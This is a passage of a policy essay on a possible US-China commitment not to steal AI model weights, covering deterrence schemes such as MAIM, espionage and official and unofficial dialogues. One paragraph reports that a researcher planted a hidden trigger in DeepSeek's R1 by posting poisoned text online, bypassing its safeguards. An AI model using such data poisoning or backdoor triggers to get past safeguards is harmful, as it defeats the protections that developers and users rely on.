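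The essay presents this as alarming because each country could also destroy the other's AI chips, though it would lose its own by doing so. A government would want to know what happens before that point. One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even without one. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself discourage governments from signing. Experts might never agree on whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

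The objection is particularly strong for theft. Suppose American monitors found what looked like a stolen American model in a Chinese data center. Destroying both countries' chips would be so excessive a response that the threat of it would not deter the theft of one model. The annotated treaty has a more useful procedure. The accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, an international council can order more monitoring or call for sanctions. Plan A could adopt something similar, though the two countries would still have to agree on who sits on the council.

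The essay also argues that China may not want the deal. Plan A assumes that China will fear falling behind, but the essay puts the American lead in AI at only about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. A confident government might see no need for such intrusive inspections. The author who replied conceded that the argument that China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up or did not see the danger in a gap of a few months. But the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since whichever country is behind has more to gain.

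Transparency may be the most attractive part of Plan A for China, which would get American research methods legally and whose companies would have time to catch up. The United States would lose more, and the transparency plan predicts opposition from the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch. It would be hard to design a version that attracts China without alarming the US government.

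Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo and his coauthors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent. That figure covers every kind of disaster, so it is not an estimate of how likely the deal is to collapse. Astral Codex Ten calls collapse the biggest risk of moving too slowly, citing two precedents. Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

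### What a theft clause gains and loses in a package

A no-theft commitment would be easier to check as part of a larger agreement. A stolen model has to run somewhere, and a pledge covering only theft would not give anyone the right to inspect a foreign data center. Under Plan A, data centers that serve customers could run only approved models, so a thief would have to disguise the stolen copy or use hidden chips. MIRI's draft would not stop someone from running a stolen model on monitored chips, but would make it hard to train the model much further on them.

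The larger agreement would also give Washington more to offer China in return for a promise not to steal models, which would mainly protect American ones. China could get a limit on the American lead, as well as the methods published under Plan A. Each government would also have less reason to steal if it knew that the other was not secretly racing ahead.

The drawback is that the theft clause would have to wait until negotiators settled everything else, including chip inspections, training limits and the treatment of military data centers. If the odds given for Plan A are about right, a theft clause that depended on it would probably never take effect. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A promise not to copy weights could be one of the early steps, although it would then have to work without most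 of the monitoring.

The clause would also be most likely to lapse when the temptation to steal was greatest. If the larger deal broke down, both countries would start racing again and would want each other's best models. The proposed agreements include measures to slow the return to racing. Plan A calls for destroying the data centers built since the deal began. The annotated treaty requires a country that wants to withdraw to give 12 months' notice and to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data center so far took about that long.

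None of these measures can undo a theft. Inspectors can watch workers destroy chips, but they can't confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a file, and nobody can make engineers forget published methods. Assuming that signatories cannot shut down each other's AI development, Finke expects countries to comply with such an agreement mainly because cheating would damage their reputations. That risk would do little to deter a spy agency that expected to avoid detection.

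Kokotajlo compares Plan A with the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two governments planned strategy together while Soviet spies stole atomic bomb secrets from the American Manhattan Project. The theft did not break up the alliance, but it helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949, after the alliance had ended.

Negotiators could reduce this risk by putting the theft clause in a separate document that stayed in force if the rest of the deal failed. The clause would lose the inspections and most of the incentives that had supported it. But a government that stole weights during the collapse would be breaking a promise that still applied, and the other side would have clearer grounds for sanctions.

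## Deterrence strategies that rely on spying

Some strategists propose restraining the AI race through threats instead of agreements. Each superpower would monitor the other's most advanced AI projects and sabotage any that threatened its survival. Both would rely largely on spies for this monitoring, so a rule against stealing models could hinder them. How much it hindered them would depend on whether spies can study a model without taking it.

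### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known scheme of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence part of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and colleagues modeled the name on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. They expect that a country with sole control of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, could dominate all others, and that a rival that saw this coming would try to stop it.

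A state following this logic watches its rival's AI projects for threats to its survival. The main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. If the state sees such a threat, it sabotages the project, starting with covert methods such as tampering with a training run. It could then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centers. If both countries expect this response, neither has much to gain by racing, and the threat alone may be enough to deter them.

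MAIM needs better intelligence than nuclear deterrence does. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country can see nuclear missiles coming and knows who fired them. Under MAIM, it has to recognize a dangerous project before the project succeeds, and AI progress is gradual enough that no single moment clearly calls for an attack.

Satellites can find large data centers, but they can't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or designing a new model. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn that a rival may be essentially unable to see from outside what AI has discovered in a small data center. A state that wants to know needs information from inside, such as staff messages, internal test results or records of how the developer uses its chips.

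Jason Ross Arnold's article for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes what could happen if states have poor information about their rivals' AI progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for a rush to superintelligence, leading the United States to sabotage it. Or they might miss a new model design that gave China a decisive lead. In January 2025, American officials professed surprise at DeepSeek's R1 model, which owed much of its success to better methods. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also expresses doubt that great powers will recognize the critical threshold in time.

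Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects anyway, because that is their job. This is a fair defense of MAIM, but it also means that a no-theft commitment could make the race more dangerous, even without MAIM, if it left governments knowing less about each other.

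It is far from certain that governments will behave as MAIM predicts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the scheme works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney sees a 60 percent chance that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance of the whole sequence.

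### MIRI's "threat of sabotage" regime

Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a similar situation, which they call "Threat of Sabotage," in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI. They rate the risk of war under Threat of Sabotage as high and prefer an internationally agreed halt. In their view, the regime's stability depends on how well countries can see each other's projects, how effectively they can sabotage them, and how long a country would need to develop dangerous AI in secret. A rival has to notice the project and stop it within this last period, which they call the breakout time.

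The regime needs roughly the level of security that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, enough to stop criminals and terrorists but not rival governments. Barnett and Scher ask whether fairly weak security might therefore be useful. Delaney advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence not to pursue "cybersecurity level 5," the top of RAND's scale.

A developer that followed this advice would also leave its weights within reach of the most capable spies. A no-theft commitment could therefore help a deterrence scheme as well as hamper it. If two countries deliberately left their projects visible to each other, that commitment would be one of the few things discouraging each from copying the other's models.

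Barnett and Scher also want early agreements against secret development. They fear that countries may otherwise never be able to trust that a rival has no hidden project. They suggest banning data centers in bunkers or on submarines and tracking the location of every AI chip. They cite the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory, as a precedent for this kind of transparency. Governments could also use such an agreement to promise not to steal each other's models.

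### Looking without taking

Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder of escalating actions places spying on a developer's offices, messages and staff devices below the threshold for covert sabotage, and the theft of model weights above it. A rule that allowed such spying but banned stealing weights would therefore fit MAIM fairly well. How easily a spy could follow that rule depends on what the spy is trying to find out.

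| What the state wants to know | Where a spy could look | What the spy comes away with |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power a project has | Satellite images, power use, chip shipments | Nothing that helps build a model |
| Whether AI systems are doing the research | Staff messages, records of chip use | Some of the developer's plans |
| Whether a new method has sped up progress | Internal papers and code | The method itself |
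| What the newest model can do | Test results, secret use of the model, or a copy of the weights | Anything from a few scores to a working model |

Monitoring is easiest to distinguish from theft when a rule covers weights, because a spy can read a model's test results without copying its weights. But a spy who understands a research method has already taken it. This problem is worse for MAIM if, as Arnold argues in AI Frontiers, governments need to watch for new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Arnold sees only a "fine line" between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing secrets to get ahead. A rule meant to coexist with MAIM would probably have to cover only weights.

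Even for weights, an agency might have a good reason to take a copy. Suppose the NSA learned that a Chinese company had finished a model that might be able to automate AI research. The company's own test results might not show whether it could. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains that further training and added software can extend a model's abilities in ways its developers did not foresee. The NSA would want to remove the model's refusals, give it tools and let it work for weeks. Doing this secretly on the company's machines would occupy chips and leave records, so the agency would copy the weights and test the model on its own computers.

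If the tests showed that the model was fairly harmless, the spying would have prevented a needless attack. But the NSA would still have a working copy, which it could use for hacking, train further or pass to an American developer. If the NSA promised to delete the copy, Beijing could not verify that it had. If Beijing discovered the intrusion, it would probably treat it as theft, whatever the NSA's motive.

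If the tests showed that the model was dangerous, the United States might sabotage the project and destroy the company's copies, leaving itself with the only working version. MAIM would then have given one country sole control of such a system, the outcome it is supposed to prevent.

An exception for copying "only to measure danger" would therefore be almost impossible to enforce. A complete ban on copying would be clearer, but it would force agencies to accept less reliable estimates of what a rival's model can do. The ban might weaken MAIM only moderately. An intelligence recursion is something a developer does with its models, so staff messages and records of chip use would reveal more about it than the weights would. The ban would weaken MAIM more if the danger came from a single model's abilities, such as hacking, and test results were missing or misleading.

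### Inspectors instead of spies

Agreed inspections could supply some of the information that states would otherwise get by spying. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so that governments "need not rely on espionage alone." They also propose inspections in which AI systems would help check that a project was following the rules without exposing its secrets.

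In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis calls the argument about leverage circular. A state would have to threaten to attack if its rival crossed a certain line, but without inspections it could not tell whether the rival had. It could instead threaten something else, such as data centers that pose no danger, but Abecassis expects governments to resist what amounts to blackmail. Arnold objects that AI-assisted inspections don't exist yet and might come too late.

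Hendrycks and Khoja answer that early work on verification looks promising, but that governments will not hurry to adopt verification without a strong reason, which deterrence would give them. They say inspections could "eventually supplement" spying. That seems about right, because inspectors can only visit places they know about. At a declared data center, they could check how much computing power went to customers and how much to research without handling the weights. Finding an undeclared data center would still take satellites, informants or hackers, and the proposed treaties that limit AI development also allow for such methods.

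Abecassis would reduce the need for spying by having countries act before there are signs of a recursion. They would try to stop each other from making too many advanced chips or gathering too many in one place. Chip factories and large data centers are much easier to watch than research, so this version of deterrence would fit best with a no-theft commitment. Its main drawback is that it would hold back useful AI along with dangerous AI. It could also fail if better methods let a small project do what once took a large one.

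Better information, however it is gathered, does not always make a rivalry safer. Pruet and colleagues note that a country may attack out of fear if it knows little about its rival, but knowing a lot may make it confident that it can win.

### The argument that leaks keep the peace

Another objection to a no-theft commitment, which Delaney includes among arguments on both sides, is that theft may stabilize the rivalry. If the trailing country can keep stealing the leader's weights, it may never fall far enough behind to fear for its survival, so it has no need to attack. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that the theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind.

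A reader defending MAIM in the comments on their article went further, calling weight theft "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Such an attack would be fairly mild, since it would hurt nobody and leave the developer's data centers running. If a no-theft commitment ruled out stealing weights, a frightened government would have only harsher options. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

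A country that steals a model also needs chips to run it, so theft alone doesn't make it equal to the country it stole from. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood 2026) cites an estimate that all Chinese organizations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone. If AI systems were doing the research, the country that could run more of them would probably pull ahead even if both had the same model. To keep up, China would then have to steal each new version, and it could not count on succeeding every time.

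Theft could also speed up the race. Arnold warns that a state spying on its rival could use what it learned to advance its own project. The leader, knowing that it might suddenly lose its advantage, would have reason to hurry or to hide its work. Stolen copies of a model that can do AI research might also shorten the breakout time. Barnett and Scher think such models could let a country develop dangerous AI quickly even with limited computing power. Each copy would also give terrorists or criminals another chance to steal the model.

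The disagreement depends partly on how suddenly AI becomes more powerful. Pruet and colleagues reason that the trailing country has little reason to attack the leader if AI's benefits grow gradually, but much more reason if AI quickly brings a decisive advantage. Leaks would therefore do most to preserve peace when AI advances suddenly, but that is also when a stolen model would go out of date fastest. Theft may ease fears while the gap is small and progress is steady, but it would be a poor safeguard during an intelligence recursion.

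### Going on the offensive against Chinese theft

Mahmood takes leaks much more seriously in a paper published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration. The paper describes Chinese distillation, espionage and possible sabotage as one coordinated campaign that the US government "must go on offense to counter and deter".

The recommendations are milder than that language. Mahmood wants the government to help companies resist distillation, protect employees who report security flaws, set minimum security standards, and have the NSA stage mock attacks on American developers. A no-theft commitment would allow all of these. The fifth recommendation is that American intelligence agencies produce a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgment, on Chinese AI. It would cover the intentions of China's leaders, the government's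 role in theft, and how much each kind of theft has improved Chinese models. Answering those questions would probably require spying on Chinese officials and companies, but not copying model weights.

The United States would give up more by accepting the same limits as China if its offensive strategy involved stealing or sabotaging Chinese models. A mutual ban on copying weights would prevent it from taking a Chinese model to retaliate or to learn what the model could do. This would matter little for now, but it would matter more if China kept more of its models closed or took the lead in AI.

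A commitment not to steal models would not by itself forbid sabotage, and some sabotage does not require a break-in. Mahmood describes how one Western researcher planted a hidden trigger in DeepSeek's R1 by posting text online that the company was likely to use for training. The trigger let the researcher bypass the model's safeguards, and the operation cost almost nothing.

Mahmood says it would be a "substantial escalation" if China deleted American developers' saved models, put bugs in their training code or took their data centers offline. Under MAIM, each side would threaten attacks of this kind. If Washington claimed the right to use them against a dangerous Chinese project, it would be harder to condemn Beijing for using them against an American one. American developers are also the more likely targets as long as they are ahead.

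## What unofficial dialogues and government talks have discussed

American and Chinese experts have discussed the dangers of AI in unofficial talks since 2019, and their governments resumed official talks in 2026. Their publications deal mainly with terrorists, accidents and military AI. They seem not to address the two countries stealing each other's models, although one unofficial dialogue proposed a related rule against cyberattacks on AI data centers. Most of the talks are private, so someone may have raised theft in them.

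### Seven years of unofficial talks

Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials, and official talks are Track I. Track II participants can explore ideas that their governments would be nervous about raising. On the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), the former US official R. David Edelman said that governments have "total deniability" about the results and can use them or walk away. That should make Track II a good place to discuss a ban on stealing models.

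The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of five essays by Chinese experts that draw on those discussions. The essays describe Track II talks on losing control of AI systems, AI's use in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and shared terminology. None mentions model theft, weights or distillation, even though they came out two months after the White House memo on distillation.

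The American participants describe similar priorities. Edelman and Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, said in the podcast that both countries worry about terrorists and other non-state groups using AI for hacking or biological attacks. Hass helped run the state visit that produced the 2015 pledge against commercial hacking, and Edelman recalled that Obama had complained to Xi about intellectual property theft at an earlier summit. But neither suggested a similar pledge for AI models.

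One of the Tsinghua essays, by Dong Ting, offers a possible explanation. Dong writes that disinformation has barely entered the US-China dialogues on AI because it "usually surfaces as accusation." Model theft has the same problem, since the US accuses China of it and China denies it. For disinformation, Dong suggests starting talks from the fact that either country could be the victim of a fake video during a crisis.

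Another Track II dialogue, which met in Beijing in October 2025, came closest to a no-theft commitment. Its consensus agreement, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), recommends that the two countries agree on norms for advanced AI, for example that neither should "conduct cyber-attacks on the other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure."

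Whether this rule would cover theft depends on what "cyber-attacks" means. Governments often use the word for operations that disrupt or destroy something, and use "espionage" for secretly copying data. Because the sentence also mentions critical infrastructure, such as power grids, the participants probably had sabotage in mind. If so, the rule would forbid much of the sabotage that MAIM relies on, but not the copying of weights by spies. Even if it covered every computer intrusion, it would not cover theft by insiders.

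The rest of the agreement doesn't fill this gap. Its call for both countries to respect intellectual property appears only in a passage about semiconductors and industrial policy. It proposes safeguards to stop suppliers of 6G wireless equipment from extracting data, but no equivalent safeguards for AI models. It also recommends joint research on synthetic data and talks on who owns the data used to train models. Those talks could extend to distillation, but the participants did not make that connection.

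They did identify a language problem that would affect any talks on theft. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security," which they found does not match what Americans mean by "AI security." An American who proposed talks on AI security might mean protecting weights from hackers, while a Chinese official might expect to discuss harmful content or unreliable systems.

A third forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading scientists from China and the West. Their March 2024 statement from Beijing proposed red lines for AI systems. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Unlike a commitment not to steal models, which would restrict intelligence agencies, these red lines limit what developers may build.

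### The fear of leaking secrets by talking

Experts have a practical reason to avoid discussing how to protect models, which is that it could help a thief. In *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Guest and Williams (2024) examine two ways dialogues on AI could do harm. Participants could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or reveal how capable their own country's systems are.

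Discussing the security of weights carries both dangers. Guest and Williams warn that detailed information about how a developer protects its weights could help others get around the defenses. Even a general remark that a developer had suddenly tightened its security might lead the other side to conclude that the developer had a more powerful model. The brief cites Anthropic's safety policy at the time, which required stronger protection for weights once the company's models reached a higher level of risk. Outsiders might not notice the stronger protection unless someone told them.

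A participant may also reveal secrets on purpose to build trust. Guest and Williams note that this could still go against the wishes of the participant's government. They do not examine the risk that attending a dialogue makes people easier targets for spies. They also consider only how the United States and China could keep AI from spreading to third countries, not efforts to stop it from spreading between the two.

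These fears are a good reason not to discuss the details of security, but they don't explain why participants have avoided discussing a promise not to steal models. Guest and Williams list red lines for AI development among the safer subjects. Two delegations could discuss the sentence "neither government will copy the other's unpublished weights", and which models it should cover, without revealing how anyone guards a model. The risk would increase if they discussed how each side would detect a breach.

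Other explanations seem at least as likely. Experts who hope to influence their own government may not want to tell it to give up a method of spying. Chinese participants may hear any proposal about theft as an accusation. Scientists may also worry about the consequences of taking part. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that researchers need to be able to join technical discussions without fearing that it will make later travel or academic exchanges harder. An engineer who knows how a company protects its weights would have particular reason to be careful.

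### Government talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. Brookings commentators Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander write that the delegations were mismatched, with the United States sending technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, and China sending political and foreign policy officials. They say the conversation drifted toward politics and trade. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, which had left the two sides expecting different agendas. Neither account mentions model theft.

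Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes this agreement to the Geneva meeting. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years.

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Brookings, said the two countries would develop best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models." His statement is the closest either government has come to making model security a stated aim of the talks, but the plan he described is to protect models and includes no promise not to steal a rival's. The Chinese announcement did not say what the dialogue would cover.

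During the summer, it seemed the agenda might widen. In July, Asia Times reported that intellectual property protection and the risks of frontier models would be near the top of the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would also discuss tensions caused by competition over AI. On September 9, China's commerce ministry said it was willing to discuss distillation in the new dialogue.

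Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, and their teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent then announced that the dialogue was under way and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. In Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the consultant George Chen said that future meetings could address more sensitive issues, including distillation, but that the two sides would have to build trust first.

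The presidents confirmed the arrangement during Xi's visit that week. The White House and China's State Council described it in nearly the same words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither passage mentions theft or intellectual property, or defines an incident. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence," but the Chinese statement still called it AI.

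Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called the "next round." It is unclear whether this exchange took place as a separate meeting. On November 10, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

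Presidents Trump and Xi met for an hour on November 19, their third meeting of the year. They were friendly in public, despite new American restrictions on AI chips three days earlier. Chen, quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), said that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might start with an easy issue to build trust.

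Afterward, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He also said they had not discussed the spying allegations then surrounding the AI chipmaker Nvidia, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Beijing had called those allegations groundless. If the leaders did not discuss allegations already in the news, they probably did not discuss secret attempts to steal models either. They are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

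These accounts are short, and the fullest come from one American official with an interest in presenting the talks as a success. American diplomats, who had raised distillation with Beijing in April, may well have privately complained about theft, but they would have been asking only China to change its behavior. Neither government has publicly proposed a rule on model theft that would bind both.

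### Four agendas for the official dialogue

The two governments left the agenda vague, and American analysts disagree about what to put on it. They disagree most sharply about whether the talks should produce commitments at all. Writing for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander proposed their own plan and quoted two others, from Paul Triolo and Chris McGuire, that they considered too ambitious. Sheehan (2026) proposes a fourth plan in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*.

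| Author | What the talks should aim for | Place for a no-theft commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Triolo, industry analyst | A crisis mechanism with agreed red lines | Model theft is one of the red lines |
| Chris McGuire, former Biden administration official | Safety agreements that restrict China's AI development and, more modestly, America's | Not named, though a ban on theft could be one restriction |
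| MacCarthy and Schonander | Regular exchanges between technical experts, without negotiation | None for now |
| Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment | Separate safety efforts in each country, with some sharing of methods | Not named; any binding agreement would be a bonus |

Triolo lists model theft alongside AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, and the use of AI by non-state groups. This list presents theft as a possible cause of a crisis between governments, which Beijing may find easier to discuss than a complaint about lost profits. The list doesn't make clear whether "model theft" includes distillation. Much of Beijing's reaction would depend on that, because China rejects the idea that distillation is wrong.

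MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments trust each other too little to negotiate any red lines in the next phase, and should first build confidence by comparing how they test models and reduce risks. They advise against aiming for "a binding treaty, or even shared norms." Although they do not object to a rule on theft in particular, this advice would rule out a no-theft commitment in any form, at least for now.

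They would model any understanding that emerges on the 2024 statement that humans should control nuclear weapons. Each country already wanted humans to control its own weapons, so diplomats only had to negotiate when and how to say so. A promise not to steal models is different because each government may want what the other has, and would gain nothing by holding back unless the other did too.

Sheehan's approach, "AI safety in parallel," has the same limitation. Each country would make its AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did. The two could share methods that improved safety much more than capability. Sheehan gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, which Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt. Guarding one's own models fits this approach well, since an American company benefits from protecting its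 weights even if Chinese companies don't protect theirs. But the approach doesn't extend to a promise not to steal, which is worth making only if the other side keeps it too.

Sheehan also thinks the United States should walk away if Chinese officials offer to do more on safety only in exchange for looser American chip controls. This makes sense for safety testing, which a government is unlikely to do well if it agrees only reluctantly, but less sense for a no-theft commitment, because Beijing would probably want something in return.

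McGuire comes closer to allowing a bargain, because he wants agreements that limit both countries. A ban on theft would serve his aim of constraining China's AI development by closing off one way for it to catch up. But he also wants to tighten controls on technology exports and keep those controls out of the safety talks, which would rule out the concession Beijing probably wants most.

A no-theft commitment might therefore have a better chance in wider negotiations over trade and technology, like those that produced the 2015 pledge, than in a technical dialogue on safety. The current arrangement could make this easier, because Bessent and He handle both trade and AI. The drawback, which Sheehan fears, is that an exchange on safety would become another dispute over tariffs and chips.

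### Chinese proposals and the incident channel

Chinese experts have also published agendas. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, suggests that the two governments draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and agree on categories of infrastructure to protect. Xiao wants to reduce attacks on critical infrastructure and does not mention stealing weights. But governments could add AI data centers to the protected categories and say explicitly that copying weights from them is unacceptable, which would cover the theft that the 2025 Track II proposal probably missed.

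Xiao treats the distillation dispute as a source of distrust to manage, and advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Washington has not followed this advice. It published its distillation advisory 12 days before the New York talks and tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, yet both meetings went ahead. Public accusations evidently do not stop the two governments from talking, though they may make a promise on theft harder to secure.

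Other Chinese experts have set conditions that would affect the wording of an agreement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wrote that China would not accept rules that the United States had defined alone. Cai also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of talent. A ban on copying weights could meet these conditions if the two countries wrote it together, but a ban on hiring engineers for what they know would not, because it would restrict the movement of talent.

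A more modest first step would be for the new channel to cover the theft of a powerful model as an incident. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a permanent forum based partly on the two countries' regular military talks on safety at sea. There, the two countries would agree on definitions of AI incidents, set procedures for reporting them and review them afterward. The paper does not mention theft, but a definition that included stolen weights would let the two governments discuss a case without first agreeing on a ban.

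Qi Haotian, who also contributed to Xiao and colleagues, thinks such a channel should clarify what happened and leave blame for later. Each side would report when the incident occurred, which sector it affected, how confident investigators were about who was responsible, and what had been done to contain it. This would work fairly well if criminals had stolen a model and both governments wanted to find it. It would help much less if one government suspected the other, because the main question would be who was responsible.

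Earlier US-China hotlines also have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They add that the proposed system gives private companies no role. That would be a serious weakness if a model were stolen, because the developer would probably be the first to notice and would have to decide whether to tell its own government.

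## How experts and critics judge the chances of agreement

Nobody seems to have published a survey on how likely the United States and China are to promise not to steal each other's AI models. The closest evidence is a small poll about the official AI dialogue and a comparison of the two countries' policy documents.

### A poll of thirteen people

For an article in September 2026, Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Kimmel also polled six people who worked on AI safety or in Track II dialogues about it. Each person rated, from 1 to 5, twelve possible topics for the new official dialogue on feasibility (the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress) and on value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

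Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the highest-ranked topics were AI's use in chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state groups, and nuclear risk.

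Kimmel names five of the twelve topics in the discussion, and neither model theft nor the security of weights is among them. If either was on the list, the former officials gave it even odds at best, because Kimmel names the only two topics they rated higher. Of the five, the closest to model theft is risk from non-state groups, which could include criminals stealing a model. Kimmel thinks this topic did well partly because the two governments' interests generally align on it, but their interests do not generally align on theft by the governments themselves.

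A poll of thirteen people is weak evidence of expert opinion. The former officials were all Kimmel's professional contacts, and the others were contacts or referrals. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 points, which could easily move a topic past the halfway mark. The gap between the groups is more believable because it appeared on nearly every topic, but it may reflect who joins each group, since people who expect talks to fail are unlikely to spend their time in Track II dialogues. The poll also left out Chinese officials, whose consent any agreement would need. Still, it suggests that some experienced American negotiators expect little progress even on subjects less contentious than theft.

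Other analysts are also doubtful about ambitious agreements. Sheehan wrote in July that binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably impossible for now. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, called trust unrealistic but thought each side could learn what the other fears and how it is responding. Even Plan A puts its own chances at 20 percent at most. All of these judgments are about larger agreements than a one-sentence pledge on model weights.

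### Both countries want to protect their own weights

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for common ground in 44 government policies, draft laws and company papers, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They collected the documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages, and rated how far the two countries agreed on each risk and remedy. They placed model security under "weak cybersecurity," where they found moderate overlap. The two countries agreed more clearly on preventing the theft of model weights than on general software flaws.

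In the United States, a 2023 executive order by President Biden and voluntary company commitments together asked developers to report who held the weights of powerful models and how those weights were protected. In China, an industry report mentioned model theft as early as 2021, the technology company Tencent described ways to stop leaks inside a company, and a standards body told AI providers to separate the systems that train models from the systems that run them.

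This evidence is modest. Two of the three Chinese sources came from industry, and the US government has since rescinded Biden's order. Siddiqui and colleagues also relied on discussion among themselves to classify passages, and did not formally measure how consistently different readers did so. However, the export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 suggest that its interest in protecting models has grown.

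The main difficulty is that all these documents concern a country's own models, and a government can worry about theft while still wanting to steal from others. Siddiqui and colleagues drew only a limited conclusion, recommending that part of the official dialogue deal with keeping advanced AI from non-state groups that are good at hacking. Their findings provide much stronger support for an agreement to guard models than for a commitment not to steal them. They do suggest that negotiators would not have to persuade either side that weights are worth protecting.

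### The argument that agreements reward cheats

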